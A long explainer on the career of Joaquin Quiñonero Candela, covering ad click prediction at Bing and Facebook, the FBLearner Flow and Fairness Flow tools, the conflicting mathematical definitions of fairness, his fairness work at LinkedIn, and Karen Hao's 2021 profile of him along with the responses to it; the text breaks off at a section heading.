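# Joaquin Quiñonero Candela: responsible AI at Facebook and catastrophic-risk work at OpenAI

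## His career and the ranking systems he built at Facebook

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is an engineering manager and a researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules from data instead of following rules engineers write. At Facebook he built some of the first systems that picked advertisements to suit each user, then ran the group that spread the technique through the company. In 2018 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked him to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms were affecting society. He later ran the work on catastrophic risk at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He draws attention because he helped build a technology that many people came to think harmful, and then took on the job of making it less harmful.

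He received his doctorate from the Technical University of Denmark in 2004 and spent his postdoctoral years in Germany, at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics and two other places, according to the Belfer Center's *Harvard Kennedy School’s Technology and Public Purpose Project 21-22 Class*. He then went to Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, where he worked on ads for the search engine Bing. In 2012 he and Carl Rasmussen built and taught a new machine-learning course at the University of Cambridge. He joined Facebook that spring and stayed for nine and a half years. He worked first on ads, then led the Applied Machine Learning group, and from April 2018 led the Society and AI Lab, which became part of the Responsible AI team in 2020. When he left in September 2021, he was Distinguished Technical Lead for Responsible AI. He spent the following academic year as a non-resident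 senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. At LinkedIn he was a Technical Fellow working on AI and "ensuring its responsible use", according to his AI Commons biography. The usual dates for his time at LinkedIn, 2022 to 2024, are less certain than the others here because they come from Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, an unofficial copy of his résumé. He joined OpenAI in 2024, where he was Head of Preparedness and then, according to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier*, Head of Recruiting, before he returned to technical work.

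### Predicting a click

Search engines sell the ad space beside their results by auction. Advertisers choose keywords, bid an amount per click, and pay only when someone clicks. A high bid on an ad that nobody clicks earns the search engine nothing, so it needs to estimate how likely people are to click each ad before deciding which ones to show.

*Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising* (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010) describes how Bing did this. A model predicts the probability that a user will click an ad. Its input features are the words of the ad, the advertiser, the words of the search, and the context, which includes the time, the place, and the user's search history. The system multiplies the probability by the advertiser's bid to get the expected revenue from showing the ad in the top position, and sorts the ads by that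 amount. It shows the highest-ranked ads and records which of them users click, and the model learns from the new data. Models that predict how a user will react to ads or posts, and so determine their order, are called ranking models.

*Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising*, a 2010 slide deck by Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues, gives an example with three ads and labels it an over-simplification of Bing's actual ranking.

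| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Expected value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 10% | $0.10 |
| B | $2.00 | 4% | $0.08 |
| C | $0.10 | 50% | $0.05 |

Ad A wins with a bid of $1, half of ad B's. Under the auction rule, each advertiser pays per click the score of the next ad down divided by its own ad's click probability, so A's advertiser pays $0.08 / 0.10, or 80 cents, and B's pays $1.25.

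The probabilities have to be accurate, not just put the ads in roughly the right order of popularity. Suppose the model wrongly gives ad B a 6% chance of a click. B's score rises to 12 cents and it takes the top place, at a price of $1.67 a click. But only 4% of users click, so the search engine earns a little under 7 cents each time it shows B there, when it would have earned 8 from A. The slides call this kind of accuracy calibration, meaning that ads with a 2% prediction should get clicks on 2% of showings.

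adPredictor, the model in the 2010 paper, has a weight for every possible value of every feature, such as a particular ad or a particular position on the page. To make a prediction, it adds up the weights that apply and passes the sum through the probit function, Φ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model is Bayesian because it stores each weight as a best guess, μ, and a variance, σ², that measures how uncertain the guess is. The predicted probability of a click is Φ(Σμ / √(β² + Σσ²)), where β is a fixed amount of noise. A click raises the active weights and a non-click lowers them, with the most uncertain weights moving furthest. The weight for a new ad therefore changes a lot after one impression, when the weight for an ad that Bing has shown a million times would barely change.

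adPredictor updates all the active weights together, which gave it an advantage over Naive Bayes, the standard method the paper compares it with. Naive Bayes learns the effect of each feature separately. An advertiser, its campaign and its individual ad usually all push the prediction in the same direction, so Naive Bayes counts much the same evidence three times. Engineers can correct the resulting probabilities afterwards, but according to the slides, this doesn't improve the model's ability to tell clicks from non-clicks.

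Bing's management invited people across Microsoft to compete to build the most accurate and scalable click predictor. In the first round, adPredictor tied for first place, and it won the second on accuracy. By the summer of 2009 it had replaced Bing's previous algorithm, and it later handled all of the search engine's ad traffic.

Two difficulties that Graepel and colleagues raise in the paper matter for what came later at Facebook. One is that the model's predictions decide which ads people see, and therefore which clicks it can learn from. An ad with a low early estimate may never be shown enough to correct that estimate. The slides compare an ad with 3 clicks from 12 showings and another with 30 from 100. The second has the better average so far, but the first is much more uncertain and could well be the better ad, so there is a case for showing it more often to find out. Because adPredictor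 tracks its uncertainty, it offers a natural way to do this.

The other difficulty is defining success. Advertisers want a return on their money, users want ads that help with their search, and the search engine's operator wants revenue and growth. The paper calls these objectives "different, even contradictory", and uses the accuracy of click prediction as a stand-in for how well the whole system serves them because it is practical to measure.

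### From ads to the news feed

Quiñonero Candela joined Facebook in 2012, when it was about to go public and wanted to take advertising revenue from Google. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, the fullest account of these years, Karen Hao (2021) of MIT Technology Review reports that he soon managed a team like the one he had led at Microsoft. He had far more data to work with at Facebook, which had years of its users' likes, than a search engine gets from what someone has just typed. His team's models could pick out groups as narrow as women between 25 and 34 who liked pages about yoga.

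A paper he co-authored there, *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), describes a model of a different design, for a service with over 750 million daily users and more than a million active advertisers. The model combines two standard methods. Decision trees sort each case into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, and logistic regression, a close relative of the probit model at Bing, then gives each group a weight. The trees can find features that matter only in combination, which a plain sum of weights would miss. The combined model beat either method alone by over 3%, which the paper calls significant for the whole system. Having the right features mattered most, and the best ones recorded the user's past behaviour or the ad's history. Fresher data and better-tuned learning helped only slightly.

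If the gains come mostly from finding good features, then the team that can try the most ideas will tend to win. Hao reports that his engineers had needed six to eight weeks to build, train and test a new model, and that within a year of his arrival new tools had cut this to one week. (Some retellings credit the cut to FBLearner Flow, the company-wide platform, but Facebook did not begin that until late 2014.)

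The team in charge of the news feed, the stream of posts users see when they open Facebook, then asked for the same techniques. Schroepfer told Higginbotham (2016), in *Inside Facebook's Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever*, that the company first tried machine learning on the feed in 2006, though he called that attempt "rudimentary". The idea of an algorithmic feed therefore predated Quiñonero Candela's work. His group contributed a better way to predict what each person would do and to produce those predictions quickly.

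*News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018), Facebook's own outline of how the feed works, describes a process that clearly resembles ad ranking. The system gathers the available posts, collects signals about them, predicts how likely the user is to comment, share and so on, and gives every post a relevancy score. In the ad auction, advertisers bid what a click is worth to them, but nobody bids on ordinary posts, so Facebook had to decide how much each reaction should count.

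That decision can change the order of posts even when the predictions, and their accuracy, stay the same. In an invented example where the score is a simple weighted sum, one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and a second has an 8% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. If a like and a comment each count as one point, the first post scores higher, 0.21 to 0.12. If a comment counts as five points, the second scores higher, 0.28 to 0.25.

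### Applied Machine Learning and FBLearner Flow

The results on the feed caught the attention of Schroepfer and of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. They set up a laboratory for basic research, known as FAIR, and a group called Applied Machine Learning (AML) to put the research into products. They chose Quiñonero Candela to lead AML. Hao dates his appointment to about March 2014, but Higginbotham, writing in April 2016, calls the group newly created and dates it to September 2015. Facebook may have reorganised or renamed an existing team in 2015; work on the platform that AML ran had already begun by then. By 2016 AML had about 100 people.

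Quiñonero Candela told Higginbotham that he had deliberately built something unlike Microsoft, where a new algorithm tended to stay within the team that invented it. He used FBLearner Flow to let teams at Facebook share their algorithms. Facebook's *Introducing FBLearner Flow*, published in May 2016, explains that the company's largest improvements in accuracy had often come from quick experiments and tuning, that a single success could take hundreds of attempts, and that existing tools made it hard to rerun an experiment with a change.

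The platform's basic unit is the workflow, a reusable set of steps for a job such as training and testing a certain kind of model. A specialist writes it once, with steps such as splitting the data, training on one part, measuring errors on the other, and making predictions. The platform determines which steps depend on others, runs the independent ones at the same time on different machines, and generates a form that lets any other engineer run the workflow on a new data set. Engineers can also search everyone's past runs and copy a promising one with changes. AML maintained workflows for the common algorithms, including the decision trees and logistic regression of the 2014 paper. Fewer than 150 people wrote workflows, but more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers used the platform by the middle of 2016. They had trained over a million models on it, and its prediction service was making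 more than six million predictions a second.

Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that a single platform could serve a whole company. He told Higginbotham that large companies repeatedly make the mistake of building a general tool, then discover that each application needs its own. The rate of adoption at Facebook is evidence against his view, at least as a prediction about whether people would use such a platform. It is weaker evidence that the models were good, since a count of trained models includes every failed experiment.

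Hao writes that Quiñonero Candela built FBLearner Flow, which is fair if it means he led the organisation responsible for it. Others did much of the engineering and explained it in public. VentureBeat's *Facebook details its company-wide machine learning platform, FBLearner Flow* draws on Hussein Mehanna, who was Facebook's director of core machine learning, and names the software engineer Jeffrey Dunn as author of the company's post.

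### The test for releasing a model

Facebook had so many new models that it needed a routine for deciding which to keep, and it judged them by engagement. Engagement is what users do on a platform (clicks, likes, comments, shares, visits), measured and used as a target. Hao's definition includes even looking at a post. One of the company's many measures was L6/7, the share of people who had logged in on at least six of the previous seven days. Before machine learning took over the work, teams had tried to raise such numbers through design changes, such as varying how often Facebook sent notifications.

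Hao describes the routine based on the account of Krishna Gade, the news feed's engineering manager from 2016 to 2018. A team trains a model on FBLearner Flow, then tests it on a small share of users to see how likes, comments, shares and similar measures change. If engagement falls too much, the team discards the model. Otherwise it releases the model to everyone and keeps monitoring it. Every few days, Gade's engineers received an alert that likes or comments were down, and they would look for the cause and decide whether a model needed retraining.

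A model might predict likes very well and still fill the feed with posts that make people visit less often, which only a trial on live users would reveal. But engagement is also an imperfect proxy for what users value, since comments can drop either because users have lost something they valued or because they have stopped quarrelling. An average can also hide harm to a small group. Schroepfer conceded something close to this in 2016, after Facebook's rule that people must use their real names had caused trouble for transgender and Native American users, among others. He told Higginbotham that the company now divided its data differently so that averages would not hide effects on smaller populations, and that it also used focus groups and direct feedback.

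Quiñonero Candela's role was to supply models and tools. He led the teams that built the early ad models, and then the group behind the platform other teams used to train theirs. Hao attributes the release test to the company, and product teams such as Gade's ran it on the feed day to day. Teams also applied the test to models for catching posts that broke Facebook's rules, so a better abuse filter could fail if it led people to like and comment less.

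## How his team at Facebook defined and tested fairness

Quiñonero Candela started the Society and AI Lab (SAIL) in April 2018, weeks after the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The lab began with five people from different parts of the company. According to Hao, they planned to write guidelines for product teams, and hoped the lab would eventually evaluate Facebook's AI projects and stop any that broke the guidelines. One of their ideas about political polarisation was to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them unless a user chose to see them. But the lab had few resources, and many of its ideas were never put into practice.

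One of the five, the research scientist Isabel Kloumann, had brought an early version of a tool for measuring bias in models. The tool became central to the lab's work after 20 September 2018, when Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela to hear what he had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from the models that moderate content. The lab got more money and people, and made bias its top priority, which Hao thinks was the wrong choice. In 2020 the lab merged with a team working on data privacy and took the name Responsible AI.

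On paper, the new team was responsible for much more than bias. In June 2021 Facebook (2021) listed five "pillars" of responsible AI: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. Other teams did much of this work, such as the company's privacy reviews. The Responsible AI team's most developed products were for fairness. They included the measuring tool (now called Fairness Flow), a framework for judging a product's progress on fairness, and a group of experts whom product teams could consult. The team had also begun developing a way to assess the social impact of AI systems.

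### How Fairness Flow works

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether a model treats groups of people acceptably. There are several definitions of acceptable treatment, and they can conflict. Facebook announced on 2 May 2018 that it was testing its Fairness Flow tool, and Quartz reported that the company first tried it on the algorithm that matched job seekers with employers. Kloumann and her colleague Jonathan Tannen explained the tool in Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021). An engineer supplies a model's predictions, the correct answers (called labels), and the group each person belongs to. The tool calculates how well the model performs for each group and produces a report that explains the results and how certain they are. It can also store the results so a team can track them over time.

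The engineer has to choose the groups, and the data often limits the choice. Facebook asked users for their age and gender but rarely collected or inferred their race, religion or sexual orientation. The team sometimes couldn't test for bias against a group because it didn't know which users belonged to that group.

The labels need checking too. A website can record for certain whether someone clicked a button, but people have to judge whether a post is bullying, and they may be harsher on some groups than on others. Fairness Flow compares ordinary labellers' decisions on a sample of posts with those of experts. Comparing error rates alone could mislead, because one group's posts may be harder to judge, so the tool uses signal detection theory, a model of human decisions that psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. In this model, a labeller senses some amount of evidence that a post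 breaks the rules, and rejects the post if the evidence passes a cut-off.

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) give the mathematics in *Fairness On The Ground*, a paper that Quiñonero Candela co-authored. Two error rates go in. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable posts that labellers reject, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of bad posts that they let through. Two numbers come out:

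- t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR), the amount of evidence labellers demand before rejecting a post
- d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR), how well they can tell bad posts from acceptable ones

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ function in adPredictor, the Bing model. With these numbers and the share of a group's posts that are bad, the team can calculate the implied threshold, which is the probability of a violation at which labellers start rejecting posts. If the threshold is lower for one group, labellers are holding that group to a stricter standard.

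When testing a model, Fairness Flow checks whether each group has enough examples, how accurate the predictions are, and whether the model systematically overpredicts or underpredicts for some groups. Whether a result counts as fair depends on the definition of fairness used.

### Why the definitions conflict

Hao reports that Fairness Flow let engineers choose from four definitions of fairness, and she describes two, equal accuracy for every group and a minimum accuracy for every group. Researchers also use several definitions based on errors and outcomes. In the formulas below, Y is 1 if an item is false and 0 if it is true, Ŷ is 1 if a detector flags the item, s is the detector's score, and A is the group that posted the item.

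- **Demographic parity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. The detector flags the same share of each group's items.
- **Equalized odds:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) are each the same for every group. The detector catches the same share of false items and wrongly flags the same share of true ones.
- **Predictive parity:** P(Y = 1 | s, A = a) is the same for every group at each score s. A given score means the same risk whoever posted the item. If the score also equals that risk, the model is calibrated.

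Suppose two political groups post 1,000 items each, of which 100 of group A's and 50 of group B's are false. A detector flags 80% of the false items in each group and no true ones, so it flags 80 items from A and 40 from B. It satisfies equalized odds, but it fails demographic parity because it flags 8% of A's items and 4% of B's.

To make the flags equal, Facebook would have to flag fewer of A's items, more of B's, or both. If it cuts A's flags to 40, then 60 of A's false items stay up instead of 20. If it raises B's flags to 80, at least 30 of them must be wrong, because B posted only 50 false items. If it flags 60 items from each, 40 of A's false items stay up and at least 10 of B's flags are wrong.

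A more accurate detector would not avoid this. If p is the share of a group's items that are false, TPR is the share of false items the detector catches, and FPR is the share of true items it wrongly flags, then the detector flags a share TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) of the group's items. When TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, the difference between the shares flagged is (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B). This difference is zero only if both groups post the same share of false items, or if the detector flags true and false items at the same rate, which would make it useless.

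The example so far has no false alarms, and adding them reveals a second conflict. Suppose the detector also wrongly flags 5% of true items. It now flags 125 of A's items, 80 of them correctly, and about 88 of B's, 40 of them correctly. The error rates are still equal, but flags are correct 64% of the time for A and only 46% of the time for B. By the signal detection formulas, a reviewer with these error rates would flag A's items once the chance that they are false reaches 23%, and B's once it reaches 12.5%. Equal error rates therefore hold the group that posts fewer falsehoods to a stricter standard.

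The Responsible AI team took up the political case in its guidance for Fairness Flow, and accepted unequal flags. As Hao describes it, if conservatives post a greater share of misinformation, "as judged by public consensus", a fair model should flag a greater share of their posts, and the same goes for liberals. (Members of Facebook's policy team took the opposite view, she reports.)

This seems right to me as arithmetic, but it puts a lot of weight on the count of false items.

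If fact-checkers are harsher on group A, some of its 100 items labelled "false" may be no less accurate than items from group B that they passed. A detector trained on those labels would repeat the bias and still pass a fairness test that used them. Comparing the labels with ones from experts can expose the bias, but people who distrust the fact-checkers may well distrust the experts too.

### Choosing a threshold by its costs

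Bakalar and colleagues prefer to start from the harm that mistakes cause. Suppose that leaving up a bad post is c times as harmful as removing an acceptable one. If a post has a probability p of being bad, the expected harm is 1 − p from removing it and c × p from leaving it up. Removal therefore has the lower expected harm when p is above 1/(1 + c).

They illustrate this with a doctor who thinks an untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, and who should therefore treat anyone with more than a 20% chance of having cancer. In their invented data, 26% of the women and 22% of the men have cancer. The 20% threshold is best for both, although the doctor then misses 43% of the men's cancers and 22% of the women's. To equalise those rates, the doctor would have to treat some men below the threshold or leave some women above it untreated. If the cancer were deadlier in women,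 leaving it untreated would be worse for them, so their threshold should be lower.

The default rule is therefore to use the same implied threshold for every group, unless there is reason to think that mistakes harm one group more. Bakalar and colleagues give two further reasons for not equalising error rates in content moderation. A group that posts many harmless birthday greetings will have a lower false positive rate, even if the model treats its borderline posts no better. Bad actors could also flood the platform with obvious harassment that the model catches easily. This would lower their group's false negative rate, and equalising the rates would then force the system to be more lenient with their other posts.

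To find a model's implied threshold, the team fits a line to the outcomes of posts with scores near the cut-off and reads off the share that are bad at the cut-off. A simple average of the nearby posts would usually be too low, because bad posts are rare and most posts in the range have lower scores.

Mathematics can't determine the value of c. In spam filtering, for example, publishers suffer when the filter removes a good post and readers suffer when it misses a bad one, so someone has to decide whose interests count for more. Bakalar and colleagues assign such decisions to the people who set a product's goals and policies, and ask engineers to check that the system carries them out. This makes the engineers' task clearer, but most of the political disagreement is about those decisions, and the researchers leave the details of how a company should settle it to future work. Their worked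 examples are hypothetical, so readers can't tell how large the gaps in Facebook's own models were.

When Fairness Flow finds a gap, the product team has to decide whether it matters. The gap may arise because the model has too little data about a group or lacks a useful feature, or because the group really does behave differently. Bakalar and colleagues advise finding the cause. They warn against training methods that force a fairness measure to be equal across groups, since these can hide the problem and make the model less accurate.

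Teams could also skip the test, which Facebook described as "currently optional" in March 2021. Hao found that none of the teams working directly on the news feed or ads had to run it. A 2020 civil rights audit had urged the company to make bias detection mandatory, VentureBeat reported. Facebook said it wanted to require fairness assessments eventually but first needed tools and procedures for a wider range of products.

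### Who should decide

Quiñonero Candela explained his views on fairness at length in a 2020 interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent, *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*. His main example was an Indian election with almost a billion eligible voters. Facebook couldn't hire enough people to review every post for false or illegal content, so it used models to find posts about political and social issues and send those to reviewers first. If a model overestimated the number of such posts in one language, posts in that language would get more than their share of the reviewers' time.

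Caste and religion were the obvious groups to compare, but Facebook had no data on them, and Quiñonero Candela thought it dangerous for a company to collect such data. His team compared regions and about 15 languages instead. They checked that a score of 0.6 meant roughly a 60% chance that a post was harmful in every language. Reviewers would then be assigned according to need, so a language with more harmful posts would still get more of them.

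He said a team might define a fair system as one that works well enough for everyone, one that treats everyone equally, or one that gives extra help to historically disadvantaged groups. In India, the third definition might mean more protection for the groups that misinformation had harmed most. He thought engineers should raise these questions but not settle them. "It's not the AI practitioner," he said of who should decide. "It's not me for sure." He wanted companies to consult ethicists, lawyers, local staff and outsiders, and compared the problem to a city council deciding where to put bicycle lanes. But he acknowledged that technology companies were only beginning to find an equivalent to a council's elections and public hearings. He gave Facebook's external Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content, as an early example.

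His interviewer, Lukas Biewald, asked how anyone could say exactly how much extra help a group should get. Quiñonero Candela agreed that this made equity the hardest of the three, and said there was no exact science to it.

Facebook took a similar position in public. Miranda Bogen and Sam Corbett-Davies, two of his co-authors, wrote in *What AI fairness in practice looks like at Facebook* (2021) that the company saw fairness as "a process, not simply a property of a system". In practice, the product teams had the final say over how to measure fairness in their own products. Facebook also judged their models by engagement, so they weren't the neutral outsiders he had in mind.

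He also had simpler advice for engineers, which was to distrust averages. Before releasing a model, they should break down its results by age, gender and location, find the group it serves worst, and ask whether they would still launch it.

His later appearances had similar themes. The host of the Towards Data Science podcast introduced their January 2021 conversation by saying that responsible AI needs as many different perspectives as possible. That October, a month after he left Facebook, he spoke about the ethical trade-offs of large AI systems at an event announced in MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives* (2021). He also took part in an online discussion with the AI researcher Pascale Fung, titled *Responsible AI Is Primarily A Human Question*.

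### Objections to the tool

On the day Facebook published its account of Fairness Flow, VentureBeat reported two outside researchers' objections. Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London said that the tool could only confirm that a model's output matched its input data. If mostly men click on ads for technology jobs, a model that shows those ads mainly to men could pass. He concluded that Facebook might be "fine with bias or prejudice, as long as it's sufficiently systemic".

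Facebook's test of its labellers partly addresses his point in cases such as bullying, where an expert can correct a biased judgement. It doesn't help with his job ads example, because the record of who clicked is accurate. The problem there is why people click, or the decision to use clicks as the target at all. Bakalar and colleagues would treat that as a question about the product's goals. That is reasonable, but it means a model can pass Fairness Flow and still be part of an unfair product.

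Os Keyes of the University of Washington called the tool "a very standard process". Keyes objected that it measured accuracy against a single version of the truth, when labellers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo might disagree about what was accurate. Keyes also said it was unclear whether the tool could handle people who belong to several groups at once. Bakalar and colleagues mention comparing intersections of groups, so the method allows this if the data exists. The objection about a single truth is harder to answer, because Facebook itself conceded that expert labels can contain biases, and the tool has to treat them as correct.

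Facebook also acknowledged that Fairness Flow could diagnose a problem but not resolve it, couldn't analyse every type of model, and needed many expert judgements for its label test. Bakalar and colleagues add that their recommended measures are for yes-or-no decisions, and that nobody had yet established good practice for systems in which several models interact or feed back into one another. The news feed, where Quiñonero Candela's earlier work had mattered most, is such a system, so the method was least developed there.

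### What changed at LinkedIn

At LinkedIn, he was the first author of *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which gave engineers firmer instructions. The paper sums up its approach as "AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity". Engineers are responsible for equal treatment. When a model allocates something scarce, such as places in a recruiter's search results, the default is predictive parity. Otherwise, the model must meet a minimum standard for every group. Efforts to help disadvantaged groups belong to product design, for example a message telling recruiters that their search results include few women.

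At Facebook, the team had focused on the cut-off at which a model's output triggers an action. LinkedIn's models mostly rank people, so a score has to mean the same thing for every group throughout the ranking. The LinkedIn paper also sets out when engineers may use information such as gender to correct a model. They must first look for the cause of the gap between groups and try to close it without that information. If that fails, they may use the information, provided that they test for side effects and the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

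The paper includes results from a real product, "People Also Viewed", which recommends profiles similar to the one a member is looking at. Women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating them. The gap was 13.3%. Adding other information about members, but not their gender, reduced it to 10.7% at best. Adjusting the finished scores separately for men and women removed the gap in offline tests.

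In a live trial, the adjustment narrowed the gap and increased clicks and other actions on profiles by 2%. This result, though from only one product, fits the theme of *Can we meet business goals AND attain responsible AI?*, an EqualAI podcast he recorded while at LinkedIn. The team also checked whether greater visibility exposed women to more unwanted contact. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and reported slightly fewer of them, while their reply rate to messages fell from 31.3% to 30.6%. These rates are rough because the same woman could have an adjusted score in one place and an unadjusted score in another.

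Bakalar and colleagues had hoped that engineers would use a measured gap to find its root cause. The LinkedIn team looked for a root cause but still corrected the scores afterwards, which suggests that the earlier advice is sometimes hard to follow.

In the LinkedIn paper, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also accept much of Cook's objection. They write that predictive parity can preserve the status quo, and call their use of it a "conscious choice". If members of a group have rarely used the site, the model has little evidence that they are qualified and gives them low scores, so they get few chances to show that the scores are wrong. Bing had the same difficulty with new ads, and the proposed remedy is similar. In perhaps 5% of sessions, LinkedIn would show people who might be qualified but whom it has too little data about, and the model would learn from the results. The paper illustrates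 this with a hypothetical set of recommendations that goes from 75% men to 54% over time.

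## Karen Hao's 2021 profile and the replies to it

In the spring of 2020 Ari Entin, who handled communications for Facebook's AI work, asked Hao if she wanted a closer look at it, and she decided to focus her profile on Quiñonero Candela. She interviewed him over many hours of video calls. She also spoke to executives, outside experts, and current and former employees, many of whom would talk only anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation. She wanted to know what his team was doing about lies and hate speech, but he and Entin kept returning to AI bias. In a podcast interview with Adam Conover, Earwolf's *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021), she said it took her eight months to realise that the real story was what the team didn't do.

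MIT Technology Review published the profile on 11 March 2021. It makes five main claims:

1. Models that maximise engagement also favour divisive and false content.
2. Facebook's leaders weakened or stopped fixes that would have reduced engagement.
3. After a meeting in September 2018, Zuckerberg steered Quiñonero Candela's team towards bias, because work on bias helped protect the company's growth.
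4. Fairness testing stayed optional, and employees' pay still depended on engagement and growth.
5. The team's work was therefore "essentially irrelevant" to misinformation, extremism and polarisation.

### Engagement and divisive content

Some of the evidence linking engagement to divisive content comes from internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reviewed. In a 2016 presentation, the Facebook researcher Monica Lee said that the company's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. In 2017 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force on polarisation. The task force found a correlation between maximising engagement and polarisation, and concluded that lowering polarisation would reduce engagement.

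Zuckerberg made a similar point publicly in November 2018, with a simplified chart in which posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules. His solution was to train models to detect these "borderline" posts and push them down the feed. Hao doubts this can work, because a model that recognises Holocaust denial can't recognise denial of the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar until engineers train it on thousands or even millions of new examples. In the meantime, the ranking models keep promoting posts that the detection model misses.

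The profile's main source for the claim that Facebook changes people's opinions is an anonymous former AI researcher who joined the company in 2018. He told Hao that his team had done "study after study" showing that models that maximise engagement increase polarisation. The team could track how strongly users agreed or disagreed on an issue and how their views shifted, and he said users became measurably more polarised over time. But the profile doesn't describe how the studies worked. Without a comparison group, the team couldn't have distinguished people whom the feed had pushed towards extreme views from people who were already heading that way.

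Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, put this finding to Zuckerberg at a US House of Representatives hearing on 25 March 2021. She attributed it only to "a recent investigative report", but MIT Technology Review's *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem* identifies the report as Hao's. Dingell asked whether he still believed that posts got more engagement as they came closer to breaking the rules. He replied that people might be more likely to click on divisive content "in the short term", but that it was bad for the business, which he ran with the next 10 or 20 years in mind. His reply doesn't answer the criticism of Facebook's engagement test, since a trial of a new model can't measure effects over decades.

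Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, objected on Twitter the day after publication. In tweets quoted by The Next Web (2021), he called the profile "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". He argued that rising polarisation was unique to America and had started before Facebook, and that polarisation had fallen in many other countries that used Facebook just as much. He blamed cable news and talk radio. If he is right about the other countries, Facebook doesn't polarise every country that uses it, but it could still worsen polarisation in a country with America's media and politics. His comparison is also not evidence about false posts. On Myanmar, he described the moderators Facebook had hired and the detection systems it had built, but conceded that it hadn't acted quickly enough to prevent "some bad things from happening".

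### Fixes that cost engagement

Cox's task force had suggested several fixes, such as recommending a wider range of groups for people to join, and acknowledged in a mid-2018 document that some of them were "antigrowth". Most of the fixes didn't move forward, and the task force disbanded. The researcher who described "study after study" also told Hao that his team had worried about users who engaged with melancholy posts, a possible sign of depression, because the feed could lead them to more and more negative material. The team proposed that the ranking models optimise for more than engagement for these users. He said leaders were reluctant to approve anything that reduced engagement. A spokesperson said she couldn't find documentation of the proposal.

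The most detailed example in the profile is a detector for medical misinformation. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president for global public policy and its highest-ranking Republican, had a team that checked whether misinformation detectors penalised conservatives disproportionately. A former researcher whose work went through these reviews told Hao how they worked. Facebook had about 200 "traits" for each user, some of them estimated by models. Kaplan's team used the traits to put together groups of users with largely conservative interests, then looked at how moderation decisions would affect their posts. (Hao's list of traits includes race and religious leanings, which is hard to square with Facebook's statement that it rarely inferred them.)

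The detector noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but it affected conservative users more than liberal ones. Kaplan's team told the researchers they couldn't release it until they fixed the difference. "There's no point, then," the researcher told Hao, since the changed model would have "literally no impact" on misinformation. This is probably exaggerated. The example of two political groups in the previous section shows that forcing a detector to flag both groups equally makes it less effective, but it becomes nearly useless only if one group posts almost all the misinformation.

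Hao told Walt Hickey in *Numlock Sunday* that this happened before the pandemic, and that engineers could have quickly adapted the detector to catch false claims about COVID vaccines. She told Conover that the team building such models had trouble keeping staff because the company scrapped their work so often.

The account of the detector comes from one anonymous source. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team declined to comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models. But the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had reported that Facebook's policy staff weakened or blocked other projects for similar reasons. The spokesperson denied that there was a pattern and said the newspapers had mischaracterised individual cases.

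MIT Technology Review later corrected a line that suggested Kaplan had used Fairness Flow. He hadn't, but members of his team had cited fairness when requesting changes to misinformation models, in a way that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines. The correction doesn't change the story of the detector. Hao argues only that Fairness Flow could make the problem worse if engineers used it with the policy team's definition of fairness. Some readers confused the teams involved. *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes management discouraging models that the Responsible AI team had developed to reduce disinformation, but in the profile other researchers did that work.

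Facebook defended itself more generally in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal made similar accusations. *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) argues that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and that rejecting some of its researchers' ideas doesn't mean Facebook has stopped looking for improvements. This is true of any company, but it doesn't help outsiders judge whether Facebook rejected the right ideas.

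Zuckerberg had given Dingell a more useful example when he said that Facebook had cut the time people spent watching viral videos by about 50 million hours a day, with "a meaningful impact on engagement". Hao acknowledged to Conover that staff would occasionally accept lower engagement in return for a large reduction in misinformation, but said they usually decided it wasn't worth it.

### The meeting in September 2018

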